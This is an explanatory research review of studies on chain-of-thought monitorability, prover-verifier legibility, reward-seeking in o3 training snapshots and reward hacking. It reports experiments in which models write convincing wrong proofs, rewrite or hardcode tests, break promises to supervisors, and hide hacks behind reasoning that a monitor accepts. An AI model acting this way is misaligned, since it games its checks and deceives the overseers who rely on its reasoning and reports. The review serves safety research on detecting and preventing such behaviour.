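In the main human study, 75 contractors judged solutions under the 45-second limit, and Kirchner and colleagues excluded four whose answers were no better than guesses. The contractors gave almost 16,000 judgements, and were faster and more accurate on helpful solutions from later rounds. By the end, they judged these as well as they judged solutions from the original model, although the trained prover solved many more problems. The prover had trained only against small models, and Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that the benefit carried over to people.

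People's accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round as the flaws became harder to find, though it stayed fairly high. In one late example, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The sneaky solution's only error is to divide 1,150 by 400 and get 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons instead of three and charges each flatmate $100 instead of $75. When GPT-4 rated short portions of sneaky solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds, but the worst portion of each solution still rated very low.

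The evidence on sneaky solutions is much weaker than the evidence on helpful ones. It comes from a pilot in which ten contractors had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could explain the drop, although practice should have had the opposite effect. The verifier scores and the GPT-4 ratings, which fatigue can't affect, support the same conclusion.

If the conclusion holds, the training that makes a model write more clearly also makes it better at writing convincing falsehoods. Both abilities are in the same weights, so a developer who released this model would release both unless further training removed one.

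### The price of being easy to check

Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the performance a model gives up to be legible. OpenAI reports that the helpful prover achieved half the improvement that came from training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only to be correct. That is a large loss on grade-school problems, and a developer competing on accuracy would have good reason not to accept it.

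Kirchner and colleagues thought their method might exaggerate the tax, because the model had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and having another turn the result into a readable proof. Kim and Lee built such a system by training a solver for correctness alone, then freezing it and training a translator to rewrite its solutions. A "faithful" translator had to keep the solver's answer while persuading a verifier, and a sneaky one had to argue for a wrong answer.

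The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. A prover trained with a version of the original game got 22.3%. This comparison may be partly unfair to the original game, because Kim and Lee gave its prover no room to reason before it wrote its proof. They acknowledge that this could be another cause of its lower accuracy. The models were small and old, and no people tested the translations. Kim and Lee report only that the text generally became shorter and better structured.

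The translator also has to keep the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong. In the theoretical version of the game, the translator then gets a higher reward for making the wrong answer more convincing, and only the verifier protects the reader. In their experiments, Kim and Lee instead penalised highly convincing proofs of wrong answers.

For a mathematics problem, a sound proof is enough, however the solver found the answer. The translator's proof is less useful to someone who wants to know what a model intends, because the translator writes it after the solver has finished. The solver's own text may contain better evidence of intent. Kirchner and colleagues saw an advantage in not training on that text, since doing so could teach a model to hide its intent.

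### Steps that look important and steps that matter

A monitor who reads the original reasoning still has to decide which parts matter, and researchers disagree about what makes reasoning legible. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some define legibility by whether a weak verifier can catch bad answers, and others by whether a person can follow the text. Reasoning can make sense from line to line and still skip steps that only a strong model could fill in. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore gives separate scores from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, which is whether the text contains every step needed to reach the answer. Reasoning can have full coverage even when it is in a language the user cannot read, and it can be perfectly readable but uninformative about the answer.

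Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much individual steps affect the answer. They stopped a model's reasoning just before a given step and let it continue from there 50 times, then did the same just after the step. The effect of the step, which they call its advantage, is

A = P(original answer | text including the step) − P(original answer | text before the step)

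In one geometry problem, the model made two remarks that look equally important on the page. It first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, which had no effect on the chance that it would reach its eventual answer. Later it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A, and that chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. In the main test, with a small model solving mathematics problems, fewer than one step in 50 qualified. They then asked other language models to find those steps from the text alone. The best judge did better than random guessing but scored only a ninth of the maximum possible given the measurement noise. Training the judges on examples helped, mainly when the final answer was wrong.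 Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained judges rated most important, 55–60% were consequential in wrong solutions, close to the achievable limit of about 61%. In correct solutions, only 8–16% were, against a limit of 72%.

The success on wrong solutions may be partly overstated, because these solutions often go wrong at the line that states the answer, which is easy to pick out. The judges were language models, so the study doesn't show how people would do.

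A step with a low advantage can still be useful. If a model would work out the same intermediate result every time, the step that states it has an advantage of zero, even though the answer depends on it. A monitor should also catch some steps that don't change the outcome. For example, it should flag a sentence in which the model says it will cheat, even if the model would have cheated anyway.

Another experiment by Du and colleagues is more worrying for monitoring. They gave a model 100 accounts of moral conflicts in which most readers had blamed the author. The model sided with the author 37% of the time without a hint, and 95% of the time when the prompt suggested that the author was not in the wrong. The hint also reduced the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. In most responses without such a step, the model would appear to weigh up a verdict that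 was almost certain from the start.

*Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reported on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Researchers therefore also need ways to learn what drives a model's behaviour without relying on what it writes.

### Whether training makes a model side with its grader

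Kirchner and colleagues told their prover when to be sneaky. A model might also learn, without any such instruction, to aim for whatever its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like one that shares their aims. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, describes an attempt to tell the two apart. The full paper is titled *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model "reward-seeking" if it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

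Their method is to change those beliefs and see whether the behaviour follows. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and meeting transcripts. One copy learned that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the measure was

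grader gap = rate of compact lists when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

A model that ignored both parties would score about zero, one that followed the grader would score above zero, and one that followed users would score below zero. The documents have to give the grader and users conflicting preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's taste might assume that users shared it and change its style to serve them. Stating the preferences in the prompt doesn't work reliably. In one trial, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

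Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 programming tests and three aspects of coding style, grew during training. It grew whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. This counts against the idea that the grader gap grew only because later snapshots absorbed the documents better. However, the growth was uneven, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests.

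Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

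| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern. In the promise test, the late snapshot had broken its promise at about the same 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so nearly all of the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. With that belief, the model kept its promise nine times out of ten, even though it also believed that its developers' leadership preferred a finished task. Its honesty, like its dishonesty, depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

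Training that rewards cheating strengthens the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks in a way that led them to rewrite the tests instead of solving the problems. This is a reward hack, which earns the reward without doing the intended task. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after this training for gpt-oss-120b. It rose only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had independently judged to have a weaker tendency to cheat after the training.

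The late snapshot often wrote down what it was doing. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, it called its plan "explicit deception" and then carried it out, which a monitor reading the text would have caught. On other tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, however, the early and late snapshots reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy them in 39–42%, so some of those actions must have come without any mention of a grader.

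The results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. They do not describe the finished o3, which also had safety training. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to favour a known party. The method correctly identified the models that favoured the grader and OpenAI's leadership on all four main tests. On three of the four, it slightly misjudged the model that favoured users, which appeared to lean towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues think this model had learned its preference less well than the others. They are also unsure whether the method will work on future models, because a more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide its real preferences.

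## A coding model whose written reasoning is judged during training

A developer who finds a passage like the o3 snapshot's "explicit deception" during training may want to penalise it, hoping the model will stop cheating. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, tried this with small language models that could cheat at coding and mathematics. The penalty made the coding model cheat less, but a monitor then missed most of the cheating that remained. In mathematics, the monitor missed about two thirds of the cheating even when its verdict had no effect on training.

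Developers sometimes apply this kind of pressure by accident. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the language models grading attempts in some of OpenAI's recent training runs could see the reasoning of the model being trained. Anthropic has made the same mistake.

### Two tasks with a shortcut

The coding task uses 974 short Python problems for beginners, each with three tests. The prompt includes two of the tests but not the third. The model earns a reward of 1 if its code passes the two visible tests, and 0 otherwise. A program that only returns the expected outputs for the visible tests therefore earns the same reward as one that solves the problem, but it will normally fail the third test. Anwar and colleagues count a solution as a hack if it passes the visible tests and fails the third.

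The mathematics task uses about 62,000 problems that another small model solved less than 10% of the time. The grading program accepts the correct answer, but also any negative number. A wrong answer that the program accepts counts as a hack.

These counts include some honest mistakes, such as code with a bug that only the third test exposes. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded only correct work, 7% of the coding solutions and 3% of the mathematics answers still counted as hacks, so such mistakes explain few of the hacks in the other runs.

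Anwar and colleagues also made sure the models would find the shortcuts. They first trained the coding model on programs that passed only the visible tests, without any accompanying reasoning. In the mathematics prompt, they stated that negative answers earn higher rewards, so a model that gave them was partly following the prompt. The results therefore show what can happen after a model has learned a hack, but not how often models discover one.

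The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. It wrote its reasoning in one marked block and its answer in another. The monitor was a copy of the same model without the extra training. It read the problem and the reasoning, but not the code or the final answer, and decided whether the main model was hacking. A monitor that could also read the code would probably have spotted many of the hacks, so withholding the code shows how much the reasoning reveals by itself.

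### Two ways to avoid the penalty

In the coding runs with pressure on the reasoning, the monitor's verdict added 1 to the reward if it found no hack and subtracted 1 if it did. The total reward for an attempt was then

| | Monitor accepts the reasoning | Monitor suspects a hack |
|---|---|---|
| Code passes both visible tests | 2 | 0 |
| Code fails at least one of them | 1 | −1 |

For each problem, the model writes 16 attempts. The training procedure makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. A hack stated openly in the reasoning earns 0, so training makes it rarer. An attempt can earn 2 by solving the problem properly, or by using the same hack with reasoning that the monitor accepts. The third test doesn't affect the reward, so the training procedure treats both kinds of attempt the same.

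The undetected hack does slightly better on average, because it always earns 2 and honest code sometimes fails. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded code for passing all three tests, about 85% of the solutions passed the two visible ones. Honest code that passed at that rate would earn about 1.85 under the table's rules. If the monitor also wrongly flagged one honest attempt in ten, the average would fall to 1.65.

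Training can still lead to honest solutions, because it can reinforce only what the model happens to write. If honest solutions are common among the 16 attempts and undetected hacks are rare, training will reinforce honest solutions most at first. But undetected hacks also become more frequent, and may eventually replace the honest solutions. This happened in the coding runs with pressure, where the model hacked less for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then went back to hacking with reasoning that the monitor accepted.

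The outcome of training can depend on chance. In one version of the mathematics experiment, Anwar and colleagues used a different monitor, built on Meta's Llama, and told it about the flaw in the marking. They trained the model three times with different random seeds. In two runs the model mostly stayed honest and solved about as many problems as a model rewarded only for correct answers. In the third it hacked nearly every problem, and the monitor's accuracy collapsed.

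Other researchers have found the same two outcomes with monitors that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) cites experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues in which training with penalties led to honesty in some cases and obfuscation in others. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) says the outcome of those experiments depended jointly on how good the detector was, how strong the optimization pressure was, and how much the training was regularised (typically by keeping a model close to its earlier behaviour). As its title indicates, a developer can't tell the outcomes apart by counting alarms, because a model triggers very few whether it has stopped hacking or only stopped revealing its hacks.

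### What the monitor missed

The table gives the results at the end of training. It includes a third task, in which the model translated mathematical statements into the formal language Lean. The model earned the reward for any translation that compiled, even a meaningless one.

| Task | Pressure on the reasoning | Hacking rate | Monitor accuracy | Hacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | no | 96% | 92% | 92–97% |
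| Coding | yes | 72% | 28% | 1–40% |
| Mathematics | no | 99% | 32% | 31–32% |
| Mathematics | yes | 97% | 6% | 3–7% |
| Translation into Lean | no | 85% | 16% | 1–19% |
| Translation into Lean | yes | 98% | 1% | 0–1% |

The last column follows from the two before it. Every correct verdict is either a hack caught or a non-hack accepted, so the hacking rate and the accuracy together limit how many hacks the monitor could have caught.

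In coding, the pressure raised the share of correct solutions from 3% to 25%, although results varied a good deal between runs and remained far below the 78% that the model achieved when all three tests counted. The clearest evidence that the pressure made the reasoning more misleading comes from mathematics, where it hardly changed how often the model hacked but cut the share of hacks caught from nearly a third to at most 7%. In the Lean task, the model ended up hacking more with the pressure than without it.

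*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 report, had already warned that strong pressure on a model's reasoning can produce obfuscation. More surprisingly, Anwar and colleagues found that the monitor also failed in mathematics and Lean when nothing in the training depended on its verdict.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) suggests that this can happen because training shapes the reasoning to help produce a high-reward output, while a monitor uses the same text for a different purpose. When any negative number earns the reward, the reasoning no longer has to lead to the answer, so the model can keep writing what looks like a normal solution and then submit something else. In one example, the reasoning reached the correct answer, 285714, but the model submitted −285714.

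The monitor did much better in coding without pressure, with 92% accuracy, but the model hacked in 96% of attempts, so a monitor that flagged every attempt would have been right more often. The coding monitor was also instructed to treat the lack of a detailed general solution as evidence of hacking. The reasoning in these runs was usually sketchy, so the monitor may have caught many hacks because the reasoning was brief. In some examples, though, the model openly wrote that it would hack.

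Scoring the reasoning for legibility and coverage would not have revealed the problem. Anwar and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, score both from 0 to 4, using the scales introduced in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Legibility was above 3.9 in all three tasks, with and without pressure. With pressure, coverage rose from 0.8 to 1.7 in coding and from 2.1 to 3.3 in mathematics, so the reasoning appeared more complete in the same runs in which the monitor caught fewer hacks.

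The length of the reasoning was no better a guide. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, but in Anwar and colleagues' coding runs, the pressure produced both the longest reasoning and the most obfuscation.

Anwar and colleagues saw broadly similar results with several other models, the largest being Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma. Frontier models are far larger, and their developers don't usually tell them about flaws in the marking. *Monitoring Monitorability* found frontier models "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable". The experiments on small models show that particular kinds of training can destroy monitorability, but not how much damage ordinary training does.

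### How much a monitor can gain from reading

Anwar and colleagues also calculated how much the reasoning could help even a perfect monitor. They used mutual information, which measures how much, on average, learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if reading the reasoning never changes the probability of a hack. They measured it in nats, which are based on natural logarithms, rather than the bits used earlier for what a watcher learns from a lying robot. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so learning the answer to a fifty-fifty question provides about 0.69 nats.

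Suppose half of a model's attempts are hacks. A monitor that hasn't read the reasoning can do no better than guess, and will be right half the time. If reading raises its confidence from 50% to 60% in whichever verdict the text favours, the reasoning carries

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.02 nats

of information about whether the attempt is a hack.

The general limit takes three steps to derive. Let X be the problem, Z the reasoning and Y the answer to the question of whether the attempt is a hack. A perfect monitor knows the true probabilities and always gives the more probable verdict. Its chance of being right is the larger of the two probabilities p(y | X) before it reads the reasoning, and the larger of p(y | X, Z) afterwards. The larger probability can't grow by more than the total change in both probabilities:

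max p(y | X, Z) − max p(y | X) ≤ Σ |p(y | X, Z) − p(y | X)|

The next step uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result which says that this total change is at most

√(2 × KL)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far reading has moved the probabilities:

KL = Σ p(y | X, Z) × ln( p(y | X, Z) / p(y | X) )

The sum in the example, which came to 0.02 nats, is a KL.

Finally, take the average over all problems and reasoning texts. The average of a set of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, and the average KL is the mutual information, written I(Y; Z | X). Therefore

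gain in accuracy ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

If the reasoning carries 0.02 nats of information about hacking, the gain for any monitor, however capable, is at most √0.04 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

The real limit is half as large, because the first step of the derivation counts both the rise in the probability of a hack and the equal fall in the probability of no hack. Counting only one of these changes gives a limit that matches the example, where 0.02 nats raised accuracy by 10 points. The table shows how the information and the limit grow with the monitor's accuracy if half the attempts are hacks.

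| Accuracy after reading | Gain over guessing | Information in the reasoning | Limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 points | 0.02 nats | 20 points |
| 70% | 20 points | 0.08 nats | 41 points |
| 90% | 40 points | 0.37 nats | 86 points |
| 99% | 49 points | 0.64 nats | none |

Raising a monitor's accuracy from 90% to 99% takes nearly three quarters more information, so reasoning that supports a fairly good monitor may be far from enough for a very reliable one. The formula is useful mainly when the reasoning carries little information. Reading the reasoning can't raise the accuracy of a yes-or-no verdict by more than 50 percentage points, so the formula rules nothing out once the information exceeds 0.125 nats.

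A developer also can't insert Anwar and colleagues' measurements directly into the formula. They estimated how much the reasoning reveals about the whole output, not how much it reveals about hacking. Their method also tends to underestimate the true value, so its estimates can't establish an upper limit.

### Reasoning that is necessary but reveals nothing

Earlier experiments had suggested that monitoring works better on tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues show that this necessity doesn't guarantee anything about a particular kind of misbehaviour. If O is the output, then

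I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The information that the reasoning gives about the output is the sum of its information about hacking and its information about everything else. If a model needs its reasoning, the total will be positive, but all of it may come from the second part.

Suppose a model has to write out its reasoning to find the digits of an answer, and any of 100 numbers is equally likely. It then tosses a coin to decide whether to add a minus sign, and adding one makes the answer a hack. Someone who reads the reasoning learns the digits, which gives them ln 100, or about 4.6, nats of information. They learn nothing about the sign, so they still have to guess whether the answer is a hack.

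The mathematics experiment came close to this. On a sample of the problems, the original Qwen model found the right answer at least once in four tries 34% of the time with written reasoning and 16% without. But for monitoring, it matters whether the model needs reasoning to misbehave, and it doesn't need any to answer with a negative number. In coding, reasoning hardly helped even with honest solutions, since the model solved 69% of problems on the first try with it and 68% without.

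Anwar and colleagues also tested a task in which hiding the reasoning could make a model less accurate. Models solved equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044, and earned an extra reward if the monitor predicted from their reasoning that they would get the answer wrong. A model with 3 billion parameters learned to make the monitor reject nearly all its reasoning, but its accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 60% because it skipped steps that it couldn't reliably do internally. A model with 7 billion parameters fooled the monitor almost completely without this loss of accuracy. A model's need to write out its steps therefore offers less protection against hidden reasoning as models get better at reasoning internally.

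Reasoning can help a monitor even when it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) separates faithfulness (how closely the text reflects what shaped the answer) from monitorability. For example, a model might write that it will hardcode the outputs when something else in the network has already determined that choice. The sentence would misstate the cause of the hack but still reveal the hack to a monitor.

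### Two errors a monitor can make

A real monitor falls short of the perfect one because it doesn't know the true probabilities. Anwar and colleagues divide its mistakes into two kinds. The information gap is the error in predicting what the model will do after it has written a particular piece of reasoning. The elicitation error is the error in judging whether a given output counts as the behaviour of interest. For instance, a monitor might correctly foresee the code but not recognise it as a hack because its instructions are vague. They measure both errors by KL and prove that

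accuracy lost ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

If each error is 0.02 nats, a monitor could lose up to 28 percentage points compared with a perfect one.

Better instructions can reduce the elicitation error. When Anwar and colleagues gave the Llama monitor the instructions they had written for Qwen, it wrongly flagged 53% of honest mathematics solutions. In new instructions, they explained the flaw in the marking and asked for clear evidence of cheating, which reduced the rate to 13%. A larger monitor or longer reasoning might also help.

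Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, which are still poor at hiding meaning in a private code. By their definitions, though, the mathematics results look more like an information gap. The monitor predicted an honest answer from reasoning that seemed to be an honest attempt. That would have been sensible for the untrained model, of which the monitor was a copy, but the trained model nearly always gave a negative number. A monitor given this information could have flagged every answer without reading any reasoning and been right 99% of the time.

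A developer can narrow the information gap by updating the monitor with recent examples of the model's reasoning and outputs. Using the current model as its own monitor would in theory remove the gap, because it would predict its own outputs exactly. This could help if the model had developed a way of writing that only it understood. Self-monitoring wouldn't remove the elicitation error, though, and the model might judge its own hacks leniently. Such a monitor might also be easier for the model to fool, as Kirchner and colleagues suspected of verifiers that resemble the prover.

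### Whether the model is deceiving anyone

Calling something deception usually implies intent, but Anwar and colleagues did not measure what their models intended. Their formulas cover properties of the output, such as whether code is a hack, and the researchers say the analysis may not apply to properties of the model itself.

In the mathematics runs without pressure, the monitor's verdicts were logged but did not affect the reward. Training therefore gave the model no information about what this monitor would accept, and it is hard to see how the model could have learned to fool it. The model's reasoning still misled the monitor about two-thirds of the time.

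Selection by reward can produce this result without an observer model. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how training changes traits that the reward doesn't target. For a trait that can be read off the output, they show that one training step changes its average level by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the amount of the trait in an output, and ω is the factor by which the step multiplies that output's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to become more frequent. In biology, the formula is part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes a trait's average from one generation to the next.

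Suppose that 10% of a model's attempts are initially hacks, and that a monitor would miss 70% of them because their reasoning looks like an ordinary solution. Misleading attempts then make up 7% of all attempts. If training makes every hack five times as likely, regardless of the written reasoning, that share will rise to 35%. The covariance, 5 × 0.07 − 0.07 = 0.28, equals this 28-point increase. Once nearly every attempt is a hack, the monitor will be correct on about 30% of attempts, even though the hacks are no better disguised than before.

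The 70% in this example is invented, but the result is close to the 32% accuracy in the mathematics runs. Anwar and colleagues' final figures therefore can't show whether training without pressure made each hack harder to detect or produced many more hacks of a kind the monitor had always missed.

Soubki and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a very small model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with an answer supposedly suggested by another person, and the model earned a reward only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

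When the monitor's verdict is part of the reward, training favours whatever the monitor accepts. The model may acquire an observer model, but selection could also produce the same written reasoning without one. Højmark and colleagues' method might help distinguish these possibilities. If two copies of a model came to hold different beliefs about what the monitor looks for, and their reasoning changed to match, that would be good evidence of an observer model. Anwar and colleagues did not run such a test.

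Some models reason about their overseers. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario a model has been given. It calls metagaming a prerequisite for getting around monitoring, and warns that models may stop writing it down as training continues. It may be a prerequisite for a model that evades its monitor on purpose, but the mathematics results suggest that monitoring can also fail without it.

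Even if a developer established that a model knew nothing about its monitor, and so ruled out deliberate evasion, the model's reasoning could still be misleading. Keeping the monitor's verdict out of the reward would not be enough either, because the monitor missed two thirds of the hacks in the mathematics runs, where the reward already excluded its verdict. The reward in those runs gave the model no incentive to keep its reasoning connected to its answer. Anwar and colleagues tried to provide one with an additional training objective.

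## Training written reasoning to stay informative

Developers who want a model's reasoning to stay readable often avoid judging it during training. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this precaution can fail in two ways. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to produce safe-looking reasoning as well. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training that rewards the answer reinforces that reasoning too. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), however, reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor, although training on very hard tasks brought almost no gain.

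Anwar and colleagues tried to keep written reasoning informative more reliably by rewarding reasoning that helps to predict the model's output. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, by Anwar, Bakker and two colleagues, develops this into a separate training stage that can also repair a model whose reasoning has already become less informative. If the method works, such a decline is not inevitable.

### Scoring each output under every text

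For each prompt x, the model writes several attempts, each consisting of a reasoning text z and an output o. The training procedure then calculates how probable each output would have been after each of the texts. Attempt i earns the reward

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [ ln π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln( (1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

Here π is the model's own probability for the output, n is the number of attempts, and |oᵢ| is the length of the output. The reward is positive if the output is more probable after its own reasoning text than after the average reasoning text for that prompt. Before the division by length, the average reward estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output. The calculation doesn't require a monitor or labels marking outputs as good or bad.

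Suppose the model attempts a coding problem twice. It follows text A with a general solution and text B with a hack. The probabilities are as follows.

| | General solution | Hack |
|---|---|---|
| After text A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| After text B | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Averaged over the two texts, the general solution has a probability of 0.55 and the hack 0.45. If we ignore length, the first attempt earns ln(0.9/0.55) ≈ 0.49 and the second ln(0.8/0.45) ≈ 0.58. If the texts were so vague that each output was as probable after one text as after the other, both attempts would earn zero. If the model wrote text A but then submitted the hack, that attempt would earn ln(0.1/0.45) ≈ −1.50. A hack therefore loses reward when it follows reasoning that usually leads to honest code.

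A model could raise its average reward by improving texts that are already informative. To prevent this, the team caps the rewards for each prompt so that roughly the top quarter of attempts earn the same amount, which concentrates training on the less informative texts. A version that used the plain average produced less monitorable reasoning in every comparison.

The reward has a serious gap, because it ignores what the texts say. If text A announced a hack and text B a general solution, the rewards in the example would be the same. A model could therefore earn them with a private code that no monitor understands. To discourage this, the team penalises changes in what the model does after a given text. They measure the change with the χ² divergence:

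χ² = Σ (new probability − old probability)² / old probability

If training swapped the two rows of the table without changing the texts, the divergence would be about 5.4 for text A and 3.1 for text B. Lowering the probability of the general solution after text A from 0.9 to 0.8 would give a divergence of only 0.11. The experiments allowed an average divergence of between 0.2 and 1, and the penalty grew automatically when the model exceeded its allowance.

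### Revealing a hack or replacing it

The penalty restricts what follows a given text, but the model can still write different texts. A model that has been hiding its hacks behind honest-looking reasoning can improve its reward in two ways. It can keep hacking and say so, which the team calls "revelation", or it can plan a real solution and then write it, which they call "replacement".

The reward favours neither, so the result depends on what the starting model already tends to write. Earlier training against a monitor may have made open descriptions of hacks very rare, in which case replacement will be easier to reach.

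Revelation gives a monitor something to catch. Replacement improves behaviour, but it doesn't show that a monitor would catch the next hack. Replacement is also something of a lucky side effect, because the reward doesn't favour honest code over a hack.

### Using the reward from the start

Anwar and colleagues tested a simpler version on their coding, mathematics and Lean tasks. It used a fixed cap on the reward for any attempt and no χ² penalty. They added it to a reward that already included the task's flawed marking and the monitor's verdict. The table shows how the results changed. Its last column gives the accuracy a monitor would have if it never raised an alarm, calculated from the new hacking rate.

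| Task | Hacking rate | Correct outputs | Monitor accuracy | Accuracy with no alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 72% → 12% | 25% → 71% | 28% → 89% | 88% |
| Mathematics | 97% → 1% | 1% → 19% | 6% → 94% | 99% |
| Translation into Lean | 98% → 26% | 1% → 23% | 1% → 51% | 74% |

The change in behaviour is large. The models came fairly close to the 78% in coding and 24% in mathematics that they achieved when only correct work earned a reward. The gap was wider in Lean, where they reached 23% instead of the 34% they achieved under that reward. Google's Gemma, from a different model family, also hacked far less in Lean with the added reward, at 18% instead of 98%.

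The rise in monitor accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because when hacks are rare, a monitor that never flags anything is right most of the time. The actual monitor was more accurate than that baseline only in coding, by about one percentage point. These results are good evidence of replacement, but they don't show that the remaining hacks became easy to detect.

The strength of the reward also needs careful tuning. A smaller Qwen model kept hacking when the reward was too weak, but with too strong a reward it collapsed into very simple reasoning, and many of its outputs weren't even working hacks.

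### After compression

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, researchers damaged models in three ways and then tried to repair them. The first kind is common in practice because developers train models to reason briefly to save money. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to give short answers to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They penalised long responses only when every attempt at a question was correct.

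After 200 training steps, the median reasoning length on test questions had fallen from 881 to 261 tokens (words or pieces of words). The average monitorability score, which combines legibility and coverage, had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. With the looser of two penalty settings, the repair raised the score to 3.66 and the length to 384 tokens. This recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the reduction in length. The same model recovered 42% of the loss on a broad test of knowledge and 24% on competition mathematics.

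For compression, the method recovered between 11.5% and 78.9% of the lost monitorability across the twelve reported combinations of test set, amount of compression and penalty setting. In six of them, it recovered less than half. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the compression results when it says that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability across the three kinds of damage.

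Much of the repair may also come from the model writing more again, since *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. A model compressed for only 100 steps wrote a median of 367 tokens on the science questions and scored 3.62, almost the same as the repaired model. On competition mathematics it scored slightly higher than the repaired model with slightly less text. A developer could have achieved a similar balance by stopping the compression halfway. The repair did help more than stopping halfway with the worst reasoning on the science questions. The lowest of four scores for each question averaged 3.44 for the repaired model and 3.34 for the half-compressed one.

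### After pressure from a monitor

For the second repair, the team trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the coding task, with a monitor judging their reasoning, and kept the copy that hacked most. During the repair, neither the visible tests nor the monitor affected the reward. The table gives the results on 192 problems unseen in training, with four attempts at each. "Other failures" are programs that failed the visible tests.

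| | Before repair | Repair without χ² penalty | Repair with χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Correct solutions | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Other failures | 2.5% | 68.6% | 24.8% |
| Share of hacks detected | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| False alarms on other outputs | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |
| Undetected hacks, as a share of all outputs | 85% | 5% | 17% |

Without the penalty, the repair almost eliminated undetected hacks, but largely by making the model worse at programming. With the penalty, the model solved over four times as many problems as before, and the monitor raised few false alarms. Even so, more than a third of the fall in hacking came from programs that now failed the visible tests.

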